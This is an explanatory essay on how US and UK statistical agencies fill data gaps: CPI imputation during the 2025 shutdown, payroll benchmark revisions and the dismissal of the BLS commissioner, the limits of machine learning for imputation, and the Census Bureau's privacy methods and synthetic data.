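1. **Home cell.** BLS uses the prices it did collect for the same item in the same area. If the eggs it priced in Denver rose by 2%, it assumes that the missing eggs in Denver also rose by 2%.
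2. **Different cell.** If it lacks usable prices there, it uses the same item in other areas, or related items in the same area. The Denver eggs then follow eggs in other cities, or other food in Denver.
3. **Carry forward.** BLS repeats the previous month's price, which assumes no change.

The first two methods use current price changes, so they do not pull inflation toward zero as carrying forward does. But with different-cell imputation, if a shortage raises the price of eggs by 5% in Denver and 1% elsewhere, the index records a 1% rise in Denver. These errors partly cancel when some cities are above average and others below, so they distort the national index less than the figures for a single city or product.

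Different-cell imputation supplied 9% of imputed prices in February 2025, 32% in July and 36% in August, the highest share in data back to 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). These are shares of imputed prices only, so if BLS had imputed 15% of all prices in both February and August, the method would have supplied about 1% of all prices in February and 5% in August.

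BLS expected the cuts to have little effect. When it recalculated past inflation without the small cities of Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo, the annual rate changed by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. But the recalculation did not cover the 15% of the sample that BLS suspended everywhere else.

Critics were more worried about individual components. One was owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, which makes up 26% of the index. Wolf Richter (2025), a financial blogger, argued in *Massive Outlier in Owner's Equivalent of Rent Pushed Down CPI* that something had gone wrong with the September figure, and that inflation would have been much higher without it. A single odd month does not show an error, since rents do vary, but it is harder for outsiders to tell an error from a real change when the index is based on fewer prices.

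### A month without prices

BLS collected no prices from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during the government shutdown. It canceled the October price index report and the October unemployment rate. A missing month is a bigger problem for the price index than for the unemployment rate, because BLS calculates each month's index level by applying a price change to the previous month's level, while each month's unemployment rate stands alone.

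BLS therefore needed October values even though it would not publish a full October index. The first two methods could not be used because nobody had collected October prices anywhere, so BLS carried old prices forward. For goods and services the error was short-lived, because BLS compared the November prices it collected with the imputed October ones, so November's change also included October's. Holiday discounts may still distort the figures, because collection resumed on November 14 and prices from the second half of the month probably include more of them than usual.

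Rents took much longer to recover. BLS asks about the rent of each home every six months, and surveys a different group of homes each month. To get a monthly change, it takes the sixth root of the six-month change. If rents in the group rose by 1.8% over six months, the monthly rise is

1.018^(1/6) − 1 = 0.3%

The October group had last answered in April 2025. BLS carried those April rents forward to October, so the six-month and monthly changes were both zero. In November it surveyed the next group and found a normal rise, but applied it to an October level that was too low. The same happened every month until April 2026, when interviewers returned to the October group. BLS compared the group's April 2026 rents with those from April 2025, so a full year's increase went into a six-month formula. The resulting monthly rise was about twice the normal size, which returned the index to its true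 level.

Suppose every rent in the country rises by 0.3% a month throughout. The annual rate of rent inflation then goes like this:

| Months | True annual rise in rents | Published annual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Up to September 2025 | 3.66% | 3.66% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.66% | 3.35% |
| April to September 2026 | 3.66% | 3.66% |
| October 2026 to March 2027 | 3.66% | 3.97% |

The last row follows because the annual rate compares each month with the same month a year earlier. BLS does not normally revise old index levels. Unless it does, last winter's levels will stay too low and this winter's annual rates will be too high by the same amount.

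Owners' equivalent rent alone would lower overall inflation by about 0.08 percentage points in the low period (26% of 0.3%), and tenants' rents bring the total to about 0.1. Wichita Liberty's *Consumer Price Index for November 2025* puts annual inflation that month at 2.7%, and on this estimate it would have been about 2.8% without the distortion. Social Security increases were not affected, because they are based on a comparison of the third quarters of consecutive years, and both fall outside the distorted months.

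The shutdown may also affect the index through its weights, which determine how much each category counts. BLS bases them on a household spending survey that collected no data in October or November 2025. On BLS's usual schedule, 2025 spending should set the weights from January 2027.

### Whether BLS had a choice

Bureau of Labor Statistics staff later conceded that unchanged prices in October were "an unlikely economic reality," but defended the decision on practical grounds. Collecting October's prices later would have been costly, and a new method on this scale would have required advance notice and public comment. The agency's computer systems were built and tested for the existing rules, and changing them would have delayed the November report and those after it.

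Graham concludes in *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing*, a report for the mortgage industry, that the frozen rents probably made housing inflation look lower than it was for several months. BLS could have made a better estimate, because by December it knew how the rents it surveyed in September and November had changed, and October's change was unlikely to be very different. Assuming a normal change for October would have removed most of the error.

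The argument about public comment is still a good one. President Trump dismissed the commissioner of BLS in August 2025 after a weak jobs report. If BLS had invented a new way to estimate a third of the price index a few months later, with no notice, it would have had to persuade people that nobody had chosen the result. The old rule gave a wrong number, but users could work out the direction and approximate size of the error and when it would end. BLS could now write a rule for months when it can't collect prices and publish it for comment before the next shutdown.

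### Would machine learning fill the gaps better?

Machine learning could not have supplied October's prices, because with no data from that month any program could only have forecast them. Machine learning is more promising when most people answer a survey and a few do not.

The donor method that the ONS tested is a simple form of machine learning called nearest neighbor. The results suggest that a more complex program could gain little in ordinary quarters, when last quarter's answer is already a good prediction. In spring 2020 the donor method gained a lot, because it used data from people who had answered that same quarter. A neural network trained on 2019 data would have learned that a waiter with a full-time job usually still works full-time three months later, so it would have missed the effect of the furlough scheme, as Statistics Canada's crop model missed the 2021 drought.

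About 40% of the observations in the BLS housing survey, which tracks US rents, are missing, according to the working paper *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter*. BLS fills each gap with the average rent change for homes at a similar rent level. In a later version of the paper, Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge (2026) find that nonresponse also depends on factors other than rent level, and they try methods that account for building type and length of tenancy. The choice of method could matter a lot in theory, but these methods gave similar inflation rates, so the bias may be modest. However, they all use data only from tenants who responded, so they would share any error caused by differences between those tenants and the ones who didn't.

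A program that predicts each person's answer more accurately can still produce a worse statistic. Suppose 1,000 people had jobs last quarter and did not answer this time. Of these, 970 still have jobs, 10 are unemployed and 20 have left the labor force, but nothing in their records shows who is in which group.

| Method | Answers right, out of 1,000 | Unemployed people counted |
|---|---|---|
| Carry last quarter's answer forward | 970 | 0 |
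| Program picks each person's most likely answer | 970 | 0 |
| Program draws an answer at random, with the right probabilities | about 941 | about 10 |

The method in the second row is the natural way to use a machine-learning program, and it gives exactly the same result as carrying the answer forward. The method in the third row is less accurate about individuals but gets the total right, so a developer who chose between programs by their accuracy about individuals would pick one that gets the total wrong.

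Filling in numbers such as hours or income causes a similar problem. If weekly hours have a standard deviation of 10 and a model explains 60% of the variation, its predictions have a standard deviation of only 7.7, for the same reason that poverty maps come out too flat. When an office fills in a quarter of its answers this way, the standard deviation of the whole dataset falls to 9.5. The average can be right even though the data show too few people working very short or very long hours. Adding a random error of the right size to each prediction restores the spread, but again makes the estimate for each person less accurate.

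### Counting guesses as answers

Imputation also makes a survey look more precise than it is. Suppose an office wants the average rent change for 10,000 homes and 4,000 do not answer. It predicts the missing answers with a model, then calculates the margin of error as if all 10,000 had answered. The figures in the table hold if the missing homes differ from the others only by chance. They are scaled so that the true margin without a model is 100, and the margin would be 77 if everyone had answered.

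| Variation the model explains | True margin of error | Margin the office calculates |
|---|---|---|
| None (fills in the average) | 100 | 60 |
| 50% | 89 | 69 |
| 80% | 82 | 74 |

A better model reduces the true margin from 100 to 82. But in every row the office calculates a margin smaller than 77, the margin it would have had if nobody had refused. The calculated margin is too small because the office counts 10,000 answers when it has only 6,000, and because the predicted values vary less than real ones.

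Multiple imputation is the usual remedy. The office fills in the missing answers several times, with fresh random draws each time, and calculates the statistic from each version. The total variance is then

average variance within each version + (1 + 1/m) × variance between versions

where m is the number of versions. Suppose five versions give unemployment rates of 4.9%, 5.0%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.3%, and each has a standard error of 0.2 points. The variance within is 0.04 and the variance between is 0.025, so the total is 0.04 + 1.2 × 0.025 = 0.07. The standard error is therefore about 0.26, a third larger than any single version suggests. The method works with a neural network as well as with a simple formula, provided that the draws also reflect doubt about the model itself. Most machine-learning programs do not produce that by default.

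### What payroll records add

None of this helps with people who never answer, who make up most of the sample in Britain. An office needs other information about them. In September 2026 the ONS published an experiment that linked survey respondents to the tax authority's payroll records and used the records to adjust the survey's weights from 2019 to 2025. Employees seem to have been under-represented among respondents in 2019, over-represented from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and under-represented again after that. Because the bias changed direction twice, a fixed correction would have made the estimates worse in some years. The ONS describes the work as a proof of concept and has not changed its official figures.

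In the three months to August 2026, the survey showed the number of employees up by 314,000 on the year, while payroll records showed it down by 92,000, according to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026). The ONS thinks its improvements to the survey probably raised the growth figure for a while. If so, repairing the survey also distorted measured change, this time by overstating it. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, find that output per worker grew by 0.3% from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 using the survey's figures, and by 2.8% using payroll data, which they trust more.

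In November, when the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6%, the Labour MP Chris Curtis pointed out that benefit claims had risen and payrolls had shrunk by 32,000 over the same three months. Curtis (2026), in *We don't know how many people are unemployed*, adds that in other months the sources had disagreed in the opposite direction. Payroll records cannot show which figure is right, because they leave out the self-employed and do not show whether people without jobs are looking for work.

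## US payroll revisions and the dismissal of the chief statistician

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published a weak jobs report that also lowered its figures for the two previous months. President Trump claimed, without evidence, that someone had rigged the numbers, and dismissed the agency's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The figures come from a survey of employers and a forecasting formula that BLS phased in between 2000 and 2003, not from AI. An office that publishes machine-learning estimates could face the same accusation, and its method would be harder to explain.

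### From 119,000 employers to one number

BLS counts jobs with its payroll survey, which is separate from the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. Every month, BLS asks roughly 119,000 businesses and government agencies how many people they paid in the pay period that includes the 12th. These employers run about 622,000 workplaces and account for about a quarter of all payroll jobs.

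Manning and Mance, who both work at BLS, explain the timetable in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. The agency usually has only 9 to 16 days to collect replies before it prepares the first estimate, and an employer that pays monthly may not have finished its payroll by then. BLS accepts late replies for another six weeks and publishes a revised figure in each of the next two months, recalculating the seasonal factors each time.

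Within each industry, the calculation is

jobs this month = jobs last month × growth ratio + forecast for openings and closings

The growth ratio is this month's jobs divided by last month's, among employers that reported for both months. Suppose the country has 159 million jobs, and the employers that reply in time have 70% of the jobs in the sample. If their employment grew by 0.1%, the first estimate is a gain of 159,000. If the late employers then report a fall of 0.1%, growth across the whole sample is 0.7 × 0.1% − 0.3 × 0.1% = 0.04%, and the gain shrinks to about 64,000, less than half the first estimate, even though nobody made a mistake.

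Each month's payroll estimate builds on the one before, so errors accumulate until the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) corrects the series once a year. Each February, it replaces its estimate for March of the previous year with a fuller count, called the benchmark, and spreads the correction evenly over the months before. Most of the count comes from the unemployment insurance tax reports that nearly all employers file. These cover about 97% of the relevant jobs, according to *BLS Establishment Survey National Estimates Revised to Incorporate March 2024 Benchmarks* (2025), and BLS adds the rest from sources such as railroad pension records. The estimate for March 2025 was 862,000 jobs too high, so the correction lowered estimated growth by about 72,000 jobs a month over the preceding year.

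Federal Reserve economist Ryan Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, quotes a BLS paper that calls this assumption of steadily growing error "almost certainly wrong." The reset corrects the year's total but cannot show which months were wrong.

### Jobs that the survey cannot see

A new business does not enter the survey until at least a year after it hires its first worker. A business that has closed does not reply, and BLS often cannot tell it from one that ignored the questionnaire. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Net Birth-Death Model* describes how the agency handles openings and closings in two steps:

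1. BLS leaves employers that did not reply out of the growth ratio, which has the same effect as assuming that their jobs grew like everyone else's. For a business that has closed, this keeps jobs that no longer exist. BLS lets them stand in for the jobs at new businesses, because openings and closings tend to rise and fall together.
2. New businesses usually create somewhat more jobs than these stand-ins represent. BLS uses about five years of tax records to work out how large the gap was each month, and projects it forward with an ARIMA model, a standard formula that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors.

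The table follows an industry with 10,000 jobs through an ordinary month and through a downturn that the formula has not yet seen.

| | Ordinary month | Downturn |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at businesses that close | 200 | 300 |
| Growth at surviving businesses | +1% | −1% |
| Jobs at new businesses | 230 | 150 |
| True total | 10,128 | 9,753 |
| Estimate after step 1 | 10,100 | 9,900 |
| Gap that the formula has to predict | +28 | −147 |
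| Estimate with a forecast of +28 | 10,128 | 9,928 |

In the downturn, the industry loses 247 jobs and BLS reports a loss of 72. Step 1 overstates employment because closings no longer match openings, and step 2 adds to the error because the formula still gives the figure for an ordinary month.

The formula lags at turning points because tax records arrive late. For July 2025, it relied on records that ended in September 2024. Before 2011, BLS updated it only once a year, and some forecasts reached 21 months beyond the data. The benchmark corrected the two largest errors of that period by removing 902,000 jobs for March 2009, during the recession, and adding 752,000 for 2006, at the peak of the housing boom (Baker 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). Decker attributes an average of 82% of the large revisions of 2009, 2010 and 2012 to the formula.

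BLS has changed the formula several times in response. It began quarterly updates in 2011. During the pandemic it added the current month's growth among surveyed employers as a predictor, so in the example above a 1% fall at surviving businesses would lower the forecast at once. It dropped this method in October 2021 and brought it back in February 2025, but only to recalculate April to October 2024. The bureau's *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* said that staff did not have time to run it every month. BLS has used it every month since the January 2026 figures. The drawback is that a chance error in the survey's growth ratio now affects the forecast too.

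BLS reported a gain of 211,000 jobs from March 2025 to March 2026. Its forecasts for business openings and closings added 899,000 jobs over those months, and without them the same survey would have shown a loss of 688,000. A critic can truthfully say that the whole gain came from a model. That does not mean BLS invented the jobs, since new businesses do hire people and the survey cannot reach them in time.

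### The revisions of 2024 to 2026

Reuters (2026) lists the benchmark revisions of recent years, which the table gives in thousands of jobs. BLS announces a preliminary figure for each revision in late summer or early fall and a final one in February.

| Year to March | Preliminary | Final | Final, seasonally adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −501 | −505 | −514 |
| 2020 | −173 | −121 | −250 |
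| 2021 | −166 | −7 | +374 |
| 2022 | +462 | +506 | +568 |
| 2023 | −306 | −187 | −266 |
| 2024 | −818 | −598 | −589 |
| 2025 | −911 | −862 | −898 |
| 2026 | −79 | due February 2027 | due February 2027 |

Without seasonal adjustment, the payroll revisions are −598,000 for 2024, −862,000 for 2025 and a preliminary −79,000 for 2026. People often compare the 2024 figure with −898,000 for 2025, but that figure is seasonally adjusted.

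Even a small revision matters when growth is slow. Employers added 211,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, or about 17,600 a month. The revision of 79,000 lowers the gain to 132,000, or 11,000 a month, which removes more than a third of the growth. Both monthly averages are far below the change of about 122,000 that BLS requires before it treats a single month's change as statistically significant.

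The 2026 benchmark error of 79,000 jobs makes the survey look more accurate than it was, because BLS had already lowered the figures being checked. In February 2026, BLS recalculated the months after March 2025 with new forecasts and seasonal factors, which cut growth between March and December by roughly another 130,000 jobs. Berger (2026), a labor economist, calls this "sandbagging" in the newsletter post *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*.

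Errors in different industries also canceled out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) revises seven broad sectors down and four up, by a total of 745,000 jobs when direction is ignored. The same table for 2025 totals 911,000, but all eleven sectors were revised down that year. The errors within sectors were therefore nearly as large in 2026 as in 2025. Because the 2025 errors all went in the same direction, a shared cause is more likely than chance.

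The final revision for 2026 may be higher than the preliminary −79,000. In each of the last six years the final revision was higher than the preliminary one, by about 107,000 jobs on average, because states keep adding to their tax records. Another rise of that size would produce a small upward revision and put average growth at about 20,000 jobs a month.

### Revisions as a test of quality

If the monthly estimates are sound, benchmark revisions should average close to zero over the years, because the survey should be too high about as often as too low. The revisions' typical size should also stay about the same. If it grows, the estimates are getting worse, even if the errors still cancel out.

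| Years to March | Average revision | Average size, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | −13,000 | 94,000 |
| 2019–2025 | about −250,000 | about 400,000 |

The survey passed both tests in the first period. In the second, its errors were four times as large and mostly in one direction. This is a clear warning, but seven years are too few to prove a lasting bias. The revisions varied so much that their average, −250,000, has a standard error of about 170,000, so an unbiased survey could produce such an average by chance.

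The evidence is stronger for particular industries. In the 13 years from 2014 to 2026, counting the preliminary figures for the last two, BLS revised employment upward 12 times in transportation and warehousing and downward 11 times in professional and business services. These errors are too regular to be luck, and a statistical office could reduce them by adding the average past correction to each new estimate. BLS did something like this for the whole survey before it adopted the present formula. The method fails when the pattern breaks, as in 2023, when BLS revised transportation and warehousing down by 145,000 after years of upward revisions.

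A revision can add information or remove an error from the first estimate, and the difference is whether it was predictable. If the office made the best use of the data it had at the time, late replies will raise the figure about as often as they lower it, whatever the first estimate was. If the first estimate contained avoidable error, the revision is partly predictable. Suppose true monthly changes have a standard deviation of 100,000 and the first estimate adds errors, unrelated to the true changes, with a standard deviation of 50,000. The errors make up a fifth of the variance of the first estimates, because 50² / (100² + 50²) = 0.2. A first estimate that is 100,000 above average will be revised down by 20,000 on average, and the office could have made that correction before publishing.

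Monthly payroll revisions are a mixture of the two. Decker finds that the average change between the first and third estimates of private employment rose from 0.028% in 2015–2019 to 0.065% in 2020–2025, or from about 38,000 jobs to 88,000 at today's level of employment. From 2021 to 2024, about two thirds of the change came from seasonal factors. In 2025, more than 90% came from the underlying data, mainly late replies. Manning and Mance consider this gradual refinement a strength of the survey, and I agree when the late replies could not have been predicted to raise or lower the estimate. But revisions have been negative on average for much of the period since the pandemic, so late employers have tended to report weaker growth than prompt ones, and BLS could allow for that in its first estimate.

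This kind of test needs a benchmark, and the unemployment rate has no full count to check it against. It therefore never gets a revision like the one for payrolls, but that does not make it more accurate. If governments punish statistical offices for large revisions, the offices have a reason to prefer figures that nobody can check.

### From the July report to a new commissioner

The jobs report of August 1, 2025, lowered the gains for May and June by a combined 258,000, and growth over the three months to July averaged only 35,000 a month. Trump wrote on social media that the numbers were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad," according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. President Biden had nominated McEntarfer, and 86 senators, including JD Vance, had voted to confirm her for a four-year term that began in January 2024.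 She was dismissed about a year and a half into that term. The rules on statistical independence do not protect a commissioner from dismissal.

The commissioner was in no position to do what Trump described. She has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Friends of BLS, a group led by two former commissioners, pointed out that staff compile the report through a decentralized process that leaves few opportunities to interfere. One of the two, Trump appointee William Beach, called the dismissal "totally groundless," according to The Hill's *Statisticians blast Trump over BLS firing*.

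The figures do not fit the accusation either. The first estimates for May and June were too high, so for several weeks they made Trump's record look better than it was. During the 2024 presidential campaign, BLS had announced that its count for the last full year under Biden was 818,000 too high, which was unfavorable to Democrats. The July report also overstated job growth. After the revisions of February 2026, BLS put the monthly changes for May, June and July 2025 at 13,000, −20,000 and 64,000, an average of 19,000 instead of the 35,000 in that report.

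The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025), published after the dismissal, instead accused McEntarfer's agency of repeatedly publishing "overly optimistic" numbers and revising them later. In September 2025, when BLS announced a preliminary revision of −911,000, press secretary Karoline Leavitt called it the largest on record and proof that BLS was "broken." The final revision of −862,000 was smaller than the 2009 revision of −902,000, which was made when total employment was also lower.

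Trump first chose E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of BLS, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans opposed it. William Wiatrowski, the longtime deputy commissioner, ran the agency in the meantime. On August 7, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who joined BLS in 2015 (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Reuters). Senators voted on dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of their opinion of him. Hours earlier, BLS had published the largest downward revision to two months of job gains since the one that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal, but this time nobody lost their job over it.

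Matsumoto was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. Erica Groshen, the other former commissioner who leads Friends of BLS, still welcomed the choice of an insider with no record of political writing. Mutikani found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data since the dismissal, and BLS has continued to report months with job losses.

Interference could be less visible than changing a number. A BLS employee told Government Executive (2025) that staff feared "by doing our job, we might put our leadership or colleagues in jeopardy." The administration plans to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees, and Groshen worries that statisticians will be among them. More than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, leaving fewer experienced people to notice a bad estimate or resist a bad instruction.

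### The case against the methods

The charge of poor methods is much stronger than the charge of rigging, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. People act on the first figures. In February 2026, BLS cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The White House argued that the inflated reports for May and June 2025 gave the Federal Reserve a reason to keep interest rates high. The Federal Reserve looks at many other figures too, but errors of this size in a leading indicator very likely have some effect on its decisions.

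BLS also had some of the information it needed to improve its estimates. It receives the tax records every quarter but resets the national series only once a year. Berger notes that six of the last seven benchmark revisions were negative, and that in five of those six cases three quarters of the tax data already showed that the survey was counting too many jobs. BLS studies in 2017 and 2021 found that a quarterly adjustment would improve the estimates, but the agency stopped the research in 2021, citing "numerous critical issues" with the methods it had tested. Later BLS research also found that the pandemic adjustments to the openings and closings formula had reduced errors, but more than four years passed before the agency used current survey data in every monthly estimate again.

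One defense of the payroll figures is that their errors are small. Since the mid-2000s, benchmark revisions to private employment have averaged 0.3% of the total, compared with 0.7% for annual revisions to gross domestic product, according to Decker. But most users watch the change in jobs, and in 2025 a revision of about 0.5% to the number of jobs removed roughly half the growth that BLS had reported for the year to March.

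Quarterly corrections can also go wrong. The tax records they rely on are themselves revised, are most reliable for the first quarter, and have a different seasonal pattern from the survey. In August 2026, with three quarters of the data available, Berger expected a small upward revision, but the preliminary figure was a downward revision of 79,000 jobs. Unless the final figure turns positive, a quarterly adjustment would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction. In 2015, BLS put the cost of quarterly benchmarking at $7.5 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a wrong decision on interest rates, but it is a burden for an agency that has cut its price collection to save money.

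The benchmark may also be wrong. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) found that, for 2025, many employers had reported fewer workers to the tax system than to the survey, a discrepancy it calls response error. Baker suggests that some employers may have counted unauthorized immigrants in the survey but left them out of their tax reports. That would explain why large revisions came with high immigration and shrank when it fell. In that case, some of the 862,000 jobs removed by the reset were real. The evidence for this is thin. Hotels and restaurants, which employ many immigrants, had a larger revision than average, at 0.9%, but Baker says that a serious test would need more detailed data.

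BLS named response and nonresponse error as the likely main causes of the revision. The statisticians' council COPAFS was therefore too generous when it blamed changes in the economy and denied that the revision reflected bias. Decker attributes only 14% of the 2025 revision to the forecast for openings and closings, which makes the survey the weaker part. Fewer employers now agree to take part, but the usual measure, the collection rate, leaves out those that decline. If BLS approaches 100 employers, 50 join and 48 of them report, the collection rate is 96% but the response rate is 48%.

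Better data would help more than a new commissioner. Decker suggests using income tax withholding, as Australia does, or the records of large payroll companies, with the yearly benchmark as a check on both. The survey researchers' association AAPOR asked for a nonpartisan review of the methods, which would have addressed the critics' best points. The dismissal may have made the underlying problem worse. Katharine Abraham, another former commissioner, said in The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner* that people who think the data are rigged may see no reason to answer the surveys.

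### Whether a less explicable model would have helped

Suppose BLS had replaced its formula with a neural network that estimated employment from early survey replies, card payments, phone locations and payroll companies' records. If the network had detected the weak hiring of May and June 2025 in time, the July report might have contained no large revision, and Trump would have had less to attack. This is the best argument for a more complex model, because most people never look at a method until a number changes.

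A method that is easy to explain is much easier to defend, though, once the number has changed. BLS publishes its forecast for business openings and closings each month, by industry, and keeps it fixed when it revises that month's figure, so anyone can check that the forecast contributed nothing to the cut of 258,000 jobs, which came from late replies and new seasonal factors. A year later BLS publishes the actual gap the formula was predicting, which allowed Decker to calculate that the formula accounted for 14% of the error. If BLS retrained a neural network each month on the latest available data, a revision would combine the effects of new data with those of changes in the network's parameters, and even BLS staff might struggle to separate them.

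A neural network would also make an accusation of manipulation more believable. Training the same network twice from different random starting points can produce two plausible estimates, and when monthly growth is near zero, one could show a gain and the other a loss. An official could publish whichever one suited the government, as a ministry could with competing poverty maps. The benchmark would later test the network's accuracy, but it could not show that nobody had picked the convenient version. To answer that charge, BLS would have to finalize the network before the replies came in, publish a record of the version it used and run the old formula alongside it.

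Even the present method requires some trust, because employers' replies are confidential and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. The method's clarity did not prevent McEntarfer's dismissal, but it allowed former commissioners to rebut the claim within hours and gave economists a way to check their rebuttal.

The change of formula in January 2026 raised the same problem on a smaller scale. BLS made it under an acting commissioner, months after the dismissal, and the first result looked favorable to the president. Employ America's *Labor Market Recap February 2026* (2026) calculated that the new adjustment for January was 52,000 jobs higher than the average of the two previous Januaries, before seasonal adjustment. The adjustment for February was 53,500 lower than usual, which does not fit well with a plan to flatter the president. BLS had also announced the change on December 15, before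 it had any January data, and had already used the method to recalculate most of 2024.

Matsumoto has promised the Senate that career staff will approve any change of method, and that BLS will announce it in advance and publish the research behind it. The agency can do that for a formula that changes every few years. If it used a neural network and retrained it every month, it would have to decide whether each retraining counted as a change of method.

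## Synthetic census records and the 2026 order on privacy methods

The Bureau of Labor Statistics still chooses its own formulas, even after the president dismissed its commissioner. The Census Bureau lost part of that freedom on June 4, 2026, when its parent department, Commerce, banned a class of methods for keeping people's answers confidential. The Census Bureau interprets the ban as covering most publication of synthetic data, the artificial records it had been testing as a way to give researchers more detail than it can safely publish from real answers.

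### How a file or a table gives someone away

Title 13, a federal law, forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a respondent. Removing names is not enough to prevent identification. A file on a town's 10,000 adults might list each person's age, sex, occupation and income. With 70 ages, 2 sexes and 400 occupations, there are 56,000 combinations of the first three. If each combination were equally likely, about 84% of the adults would have one that nobody else shared. Fewer would be unique in practice because some combinations are more common than others, but an employer or data broker who knew someone's age, sex and occupation could often find that person's record and learn their income.

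Tables carry the same risk. In an example from CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), only one Asian woman over 75 lives in a neighborhood, so anyone who knows her can learn from a table of poverty by age, sex and race whether she is poor.

An office can withhold the sensitive number, which is called suppression, but it usually has to withhold others too. This table counts poor residents of two towns:

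| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Town B | 55 | 12 | 67 |
| Total | 95 | 13 | 108 |

If the office hides only the 1, a reader can recover it by subtracting 40 from 41. To protect that person and still publish the totals, the office has to hide all four figures inside the table. The reader then knows only that the missing number is between 0 and 13.

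Coarsening instead reduces detail by rounding, grouping ages or merging towns. Small places lose the most information under both methods. North Carolina's state budget office (NC OSBM, 2026) explains that the Census Bureau therefore developed ways to change the data slightly so that it could publish more of them. Starting in 1990, the bureau swapped the locations of some households with those of similar households nearby, according to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census*.

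For the 2020 census it adopted differential privacy, which adds random numbers under a mathematical guarantee. Take any two datasets that differ in one person's record. For every possible published result,

probability of the result with the person ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without the person

A small ε (epsilon) means that the published figures reveal little about any one person. In the simplest version, the office adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count. If ε is 0.5, the average error is 2 people whatever the size of the count, which is serious for a city block of 12 people but trivial for a county of 100,000. For a fixed total ε, the average error grows with the number of tables, because the ε values of separate tables add up. To publish 100 tables about the same people within a total of 0.5, the office would have to give each table an ε of 0.005, and the average error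 would be 200 people.

### Building a person one variable at a time

To produce synthetic data, the office fits a model to the real records, draws new records from it and publishes those in place of the real ones. These records differ from the artificial survey respondents that some researchers create with language models, because the office fits its model to real people's answers to the same questions.

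The usual method builds each record in steps, using the fact that the probability of any combination of traits is a product:

P(place, age, schooling, income) = P(place) × P(age | place) × P(schooling | place, age) × P(income | place, age, schooling)

The vertical bar means "given". Freiman, Totty and Dajani, in *Fully Synthetic Data for the American Community Survey*, describe how the Census Bureau applied this to its largest household survey:

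1. The program draws a location for each synthetic record from the locations in the real data.
2. It grows a decision tree that predicts the next variable from those already drawn. The tree splits the real records into groups, such as people in their forties with a degree.
3. It finds the group that matches the synthetic person and draws a value at random from that group.
4. It repeats the last two steps for each remaining variable.

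Drawing household members separately could give a 30-year-old a spouse of 85. The program therefore draws a few important traits of the household and its members together, such as the ages of spouses and children, and fills in the rest afterwards. For large households, a separate routine adds artificial people until the household reaches the right size. The model also uses summaries such as the county's median income as predictors, so that the artificial records reflect differences between rich and poor counties.

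A relation survives this process only if the model includes it. Take 1,000 people in their fifties, of whom 200 have a disability. Among them 30% are poor, compared with 10% of the other 800. Now suppose that the model draws income from age and schooling but not from disability:

| | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled and poor | 60 | 28 |
| Disabled and not poor | 140 | 172 |
| Not disabled and poor | 80 | 112 |
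| Neither | 720 | 688 |

The synthetic data have the right number of disabled people and the right number of poor people, but disabled and nondisabled people now have the same poverty rate, 14%. A researcher would conclude, with a narrow margin of error, that disability is unrelated to poverty. A decision tree can erase this relationship even when disability is among its predictors, because it stops splitting when groups get small. Relationships within small populations are most at risk, and those populations also lose the most from suppression.

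The model also carries over the sampling error of the real survey, and drawing new people from the model adds a second random error of about the same size. The true margin of error for an average is about 1.4 times as wide as a user would calculate from the file, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. As with imputed answers, the office can publish several versions of the file so that users can measure the extra error.

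| Method | What users get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | True figures in less detail | Small places and groups disappear into larger ones |
| Suppression | True figures with gaps | Hiding one cell means hiding others |
| Noise infusion | Full detail with random errors | The errors are large relative to small counts |
| Synthetic data | Full detail about artificial people | Relations missing from the model vanish |

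### Two American files

The Census Bureau's main earlier experience with synthetic data was the SIPP Synthetic Beta. This file combined answers to the Survey of Income and Program Participation, which follows households over several years, with tax records of earnings and Social Security records of benefits. The real linked file was too revealing to publish, because anyone with access to tax records could match an exact earnings history to its owner. The Bureau therefore replaced everything except sex and a link to the person's first spouse with values drawn from models. Researchers could ask the Bureau to rerun their programs on the real data. Each request produced a synthetic and a real result to compare, but only for the questions that researchers asked.

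Freiman and colleagues tested their prototype for the American Community Survey more systematically. They compiled thousands of statistics, including about 1,700 from models such as regressions. They tried to calculate each one from the internal data, from the synthetic data and from the Public Use Microdata Sample, the file of real records that the Bureau already publishes with some details removed or altered. Almost 300 of the 1,700 model-based statistics could not be calculated from the public file.

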